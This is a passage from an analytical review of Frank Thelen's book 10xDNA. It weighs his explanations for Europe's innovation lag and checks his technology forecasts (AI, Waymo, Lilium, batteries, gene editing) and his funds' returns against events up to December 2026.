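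Both causes may be at work, and one can produce the other. Deutsche Bank Research lists fear of risk alongside costly dismissals, scarce venture capital and high taxes and contributions, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Was Deutschlands Innovationskraft bremst* (2026). Suppose a project costs €8 million and has a 10% chance of bringing in €100 million. On average it earns €2 million, so a company should try it. If shutting down a failed project costs another €4 million in severance pay, the project loses €1.6 million on average. Refusing it is then the right financial decision, even though it will look timid to an American visitor.

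### What would separate attitude from structure

The ideal evidence would compare equally ambitious people in different surroundings. For years the United States gave out many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery. A researcher could compare European engineers who won with those who lost, and count the companies each group later founded. Everyone in the lottery wanted to go, so the two groups should be about equally ambitious. If the winners founded far more companies, the difference would be due to their surroundings.

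A large company could test the effect of attitude by choosing some departments at random, keeping their budgets the same, and training only their managers to look for tenfold improvements. If Thelen is right, these departments would start bolder projects and, after some years, achieve more with them than the other departments. Changing the managers' bonuses instead would test the effect of incentives.

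Comparisons between EU countries are easier to make but less conclusive. Germany puts less than 1% of its economic output into software and Sweden about 4%, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsche Bank* (2026). The GDPR and the single market apply to both countries, so neither can easily explain a fourfold difference. This counts against both the structural explanation and Thelen's emphasis on the GDPR. It doesn't establish that Swedes are bolder, since manufacturing makes up a smaller share of Sweden's economy and Swedish households and pension funds put far more of their savings into shares.

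### Thelen's later statements on AI

Thelen has mostly kept to the book's position. At a congress in Zurich in April 2026, he again warned that Europe was falling behind technologically and said that AI laboratories are now developing the technologies that will change our lives, according to *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* (2026), a notice in his newsroom. In an undated LinkedIn post in his *Newsroom*, he dismisses the warnings of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about losing control of AI. He thinks Altman mainly wants to save money on training before a stock market launch, and that "we need to slow down" simply sounds better. He offers no evidence for this motive, and even if he is right, the warning could still be correct. He has a financial interest in the subject, since *Press & articles*, a list on his website, includes a report that he is launching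 an exchange-traded fund for AI. None of these statements deals with the EU AI Act, so it is unclear whether he objects to it as strongly as to the GDPR.

Others were making similar complaints in late 2026. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), Siemens head Roland Busch warned about European regulation and marvelled at the pace of innovation in China. The commentator Sascha Lobo blamed Germany's lag in AI on too little investment and too much bureaucracy, according to WinFuture's *Schwache KI-Strategie* (2026). Thelen's alarm has become common in Germany, though his emphasis on attitude is less widely shared.

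### Reception

The book sold well. Goldmann calls it a "SPIEGEL-Bestseller" in the paperback, a reference to the sales rankings of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, but gives no rank, date or number of copies. Tech.eu called it one of the top-ranked non-fiction books in Germany. Thelen was already famous from television, so the sales show that many people wanted to read him but are little evidence of whether his argument persuaded them.

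Independent reviews are hard to find, and most of the accessible coverage is promotional or close to it. Tech.eu's announcement of the English edition tells readers where to order the book and says it is "bound to be an amazing read", which suggests that the writer had not read it yet. The Belgian station BRF1 combined publicity text with a prize draw for a copy. ELO, a company that sells software for digitising paperwork, interviewed Thelen at length for its customer magazine. The questions were friendly, and nobody challenged his claim about the GDPR.

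Basic Thinking reviewed Thelen's earlier book, *Startup-DNA*, and noted that he rarely gives an interview or appears on television without warning that Germany could miss out on the new technologies.

Readers seem to like *10xDNA* moderately well. The English edition averages 3.65 out of 5 from 50 ratings on the second-hand bookseller Bookbot. The reading app reado lists only two posts about the book, and in one of them a reader says they took a great deal from it. These samples are far too small to represent the readers of a bestseller, most of whom read it in German. There is no sign of a critical consensus for or against the book.

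## How the forecasts stand in December 2026

It is too early for a final judgement of Thelen's forecasts. Tech.eu noted that the book looks about ten years ahead, so most of them fall due around 2030. About two thirds of that time has passed by December 2026, but a technology improving exponentially, on course to be ten times as good after ten years, would be only about four and a half times as good by now.

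### Artificial intelligence since 2020

The first edition came out the same month OpenAI described GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Six months later, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with almost the accuracy of laboratory measurements, a good early example of AI as the "catalyst" Thelen had in mind. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and companies began to buy AI chips in enormous numbers.

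The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, about 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.5 years. The disk storage behind Gmail took about eight years for the same gain. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

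Computing power is an excellent example of Thelen's 10x, but it is only one ingredient of capable AI. Companies use many of the new chips to serve customers, which makes AI more widely available without making it more capable. Training a model with ten times as much computing also doesn't make it ten times as good. In experiments that OpenAI published in 2020, a language model's error in predicting the next word shrank in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used in training. Ten times the computing therefore cut the error by only about 11%.

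A small cut in that error can still make a large difference to what a model can do. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The score rose much faster than quarterly chip sales, which grew about fivefold in computing power over the same period. Because the score can't go above 100%, it has almost no room left to rise, however good the models become.

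The economy has changed far less. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Thelen's prediction that AI would reshape the economy has not yet come true.

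### How common underestimation was

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

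Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. He now thinks he gave too little weight to how exponential progress looks on such a test, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%.

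Forecasters did better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on a test of simple computer tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

This record favours Thelen's general outlook, since people who expected AI to improve at a modest pace were mostly wrong. But Todd scores forecasts that have numbers and dates. Thelen's statement that AI will affect nearly every industry has neither, so he can't claim the same credit for it.

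### Schmidt's forecast about China

*10xDNA* quotes one AI forecast with dates, Eric Schmidt's prediction that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and dominate by 2030. Whether China had caught up by 2020 depends on the measure. In 2020 it overtook the United States in its share of citations of AI journal articles, but it had no language model that matched GPT-3.

Schmidt's forecast of a Chinese lead in 2025 was wrong, though it was closer than it had seemed for a while. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 about four months after the first version of o1 appeared. But in December 2026 the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It may also lead in using AI in factories, since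 it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

A shortage of chips explains part of the gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In late November 2026 Nvidia also stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to reports from The Verge collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Despite the restrictions, Bloomberg has reported that unapproved Nvidia chips reached at least two data centres in China.

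Schmidt made his prediction in 2017, long before these controls. He then chaired a US government commission on AI that recommended tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment. His forecast may have failed partly because people in Washington, himself included, took the danger seriously. Chinese dominance by 2030 is still possible, but China would have to close the gap and build a clear lead in about four years. Schmidt did better with a prediction in July 2025, when Todd says he was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy" at the time.

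Thelen's own warning about Europe has held up better than the forecast he borrowed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Germany and Britain, both traditional powers in supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputers, where large American companies dominate. European companies can rent computing power from abroad through the cloud, so the location of the machines matters less, but renting makes these companies dependent on American suppliers.

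### The other technologies

Thelen's other technologies have had very different fortunes.

| Technology | Event or figure | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxis | Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, up from 50,000 in May 2024 | permits, mapping and vehicles for each new city |
| Air taxis | Lilium filed for insolvency in October 2024 | certification, weight of batteries, capital |
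| Cultivated meat | Singapore approved the first product in December 2020 | production cost, demand, bans in some places |
| Batteries | an average battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 | cost of materials |
| Solar power | the world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024, four times as much as in 2020 | grid connections, low demand at midday |
| Gene editing | Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023 | a price of $2.2 million per patient in the United States |
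| Quantum computing | Google showed in December 2024 that a larger group of its qubits can make fewer errors | few useful tasks so far |

Waymo's rides increased fivefold in less than a year, a pace that fits Thelen's thesis well. But his claim that the taxis in Phoenix had been driverless since 2018 was premature, because most rides had a Waymo employee behind the wheel until October 2020.

Gene editing also arrived roughly as he predicted. Casgevy, the treatment approved in Britain, can free people with sickle-cell disease from attacks of severe pain. But hospitals can treat only a limited number of patients, because doctors have to collect each patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, destroy the remaining bone marrow cells with chemotherapy and then return the edited stem cells.

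Most of the expected benefits of quantum computing have yet to arrive, as Thelen implied when he assigned it to his third era, but investors are willing to put money into it. In 2026 the investment firm MIG Capital announced in the press release *Beteiligungsunternehmen IQM geht an die Börse* that IQM, a European quantum computer maker in its portfolio, was going public.

Lilium is the most awkward case for Thelen, because he had backed it. Four graduates of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) founded the company in 2015 to build an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, and TUM lists Thelen among the investors. By 2020 Lilium was worth more than $1 billion and had over 450 employees, according to TUM's *Valuation of start-up Lilium tops $1 billion*. Its aircraft was meant to carry a pilot and four passengers up to 300 kilometres. By 2024 the company had run out of money without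 ever carrying a paying passenger. Its share price fell by 83% that year, from €1.12 to €0.19, according to the price page *Lilium Aktie*. A rescue by new investors fell through in early 2025.

Much of the difficulty was physical. An aircraft hovers by pushing air downwards, and the power needed is proportional to 1/√A, where A is the total area of its fans. Lilium chose 36 small fans, which suit fast forward flight but use a lot of power at take-off and landing. The battery had to supply that power and still leave enough energy for the journey. The company also had to prove to the European aviation regulator that the whole aircraft was safe, which takes years of testing before the first sale.

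### The S-curve objection

Thelen's critics can object that exponential growth never lasts. Most technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a limit. The simplest version is the logistic curve, on which growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit has already gone. Suppose a technology starts at 1% of its limit and at first doubles every year:

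| Years | Exponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% of the limit | 1% of the limit |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% |

After three years, ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference between the two paths, but after ten years the paths are more than a factor of ten apart. An investor can't tell from the early figures alone which path the technology is on, and has to ask what would stop its progress.

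The fall in battery prices may already be slowing in this way. A dollar bought about eight times as much battery capacity in 2020 as in 2010, an increase of 23% a year. In 2025 it bought only about 27% more than in 2020, or 5% a year. Inflation explains only part of the slowdown. As manufacturing gets cheaper, raw materials make up a larger share of the price, and better factories do little to make lithium cheaper.

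Demand can set the limit too. German solar panels all produce most of their power around midday, and in 2024 wholesale electricity prices in Germany were negative for 457 hours. Another panel is worth little in those hours, however cheap it is. Demand is a bigger problem for cultivated meat, which has to compete with chicken that most people already like and can afford.

The nearest limit on AI may be money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They can borrow or issue shares, but lenders will eventually want profits. If computing power grew 2.5-fold every year for a decade, it would increase almost ten-thousandfold, and it is hard to see who would pay for that.

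Thelen can reasonably reply that growth can continue if a new S-curve begins before the old one flattens. Todd lists four sources of progress in AI: training on more data, training by trial and error, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it work as an agent. All four were still working in late 2026, and if one slowed down, another could make up for it. Technologies can also raise each other's limits, as Thelen's toolkit suggests. For example, cheap batteries store midday solar power for the evening, which makes it worth buying more solar panels. Thelen also doesn't need growth to be endless, because a limit of a hundred times today's level still leaves room for a tenfold improvement.

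He could add that people choose some of the limits. After Lilium's insolvency, TUM complained in a statement that petty reservations too often hold back great ideas in Germany, and wished for more enthusiasm for success. The budget committee of the German parliament had just declined to support a €50 million loan guarantee. TUM has an obvious attachment to a company its graduates founded, but the complaint has some merit, because regulators and politicians can decide to move faster. Still, it only partly explains Lilium's failure. More enthusiasm would have given the company more time, but not lighter batteries. Lilium had already spent more than a billion euros, private investors weren't willing to rescue it either, and its richer American competitors had no certificate for their aircraft at that point.

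### Thelen's financial interest

Thelen stands to profit if readers come to share his view of the future. He praises Malta and an energy storage start-up from Freigeist's portfolio, but he doesn't name the start-up, so readers can't check that praise. His losses on Lilium suggest that he believes in what he promotes, but they don't inspire confidence in his judgement.

The paperback also has a ten-page chapter on financial markets, which was well timed for Thelen's own 10xDNA fund. The fund's institutional version opened on 1 September 2021, according to Fonds professionell's *TEQ* (2026), a month before the paperback appeared. Thelen said investors could triple their money in four to eight years, according to Börse Online's *DHDL-Investor Frank Thelen* (2026). That requires an annual return of 15% to 32%.

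The institutional fund lost 56% in 2022. It gained 48% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, and by 13 May 2026 it was 51% above its starting value, a return of about 9% a year. At the end of March 2026 it was still about 1% below its starting value, but it rose 31% in April and another 17% in the first half of May. To triple within eight years, it would have to gain about 23% a year from mid-May 2026.

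The Nasdaq Composite, a broad American index dominated by technology companies, rose from about 15,300 points when the fund opened to about 26,000 in 2026, a gain of roughly 70% in dollars and 75% in euros. The end dates for the fund and the index don't match exactly, but an investor would probably have done better with the index, with much smaller losses along the way. The fund was at one point almost 65% below its peak.

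The measured return of Thelen's fund depends heavily on the date chosen. On 1 April 2026 the version for private investors had returned 9.8% a year over three years, according to BAWAG's *TEQ* (2026). A BNP Paribas fund with a similar theme had returned 16.7% a year by the same day, according to ABN AMRO's *BNP Disruptive Technology Dis* (2026). Eleven weeks later the three-year figure for Thelen's fund had risen to 18.7% a year, according to easybank's *TEQ* (2026).

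The fund would be a weak test of the book whatever the dates chosen. It opened near the top of a boom in technology shares, which rising interest rates hit hard in 2022. The fund also changed its method. *Wir haben die harte Realität der Börse kennengelernt* (2025), a notice in Thelen's newsroom, says that the team stopped making risky bets on young companies and now estimates the value of a company's future cash flows. The fund merged with another and took the name TEQ – Disruptive Technologies. Two of its three largest holdings in April 2026 had little to do with the toolkit of the future: Compass Pathways, the largest, develops a psychedelic drug for depression, and Oscar Health, the third largest, is a health insurer.

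Thelen's separate AI fund, which follows an index his team designed, is closer to the thesis. It gained about 34% between its stock market launch in January 2026 and mid-August, compared with 16% for the MSCI World, a broad index of shares from rich countries. The figures come from *KI-ETF von Frank Thelen* (2026), another notice in his newsroom, which also reports that few investors have bought the fund. The gain is weak evidence for a forecast for 2030, because it covers only seven months in which AI shares did well.

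Share prices are a poor measure of technological progress because competition can pass most of the benefit to customers. In 2024, solar power had its best year up to that point, yet several of the largest panel manufacturers lost money.
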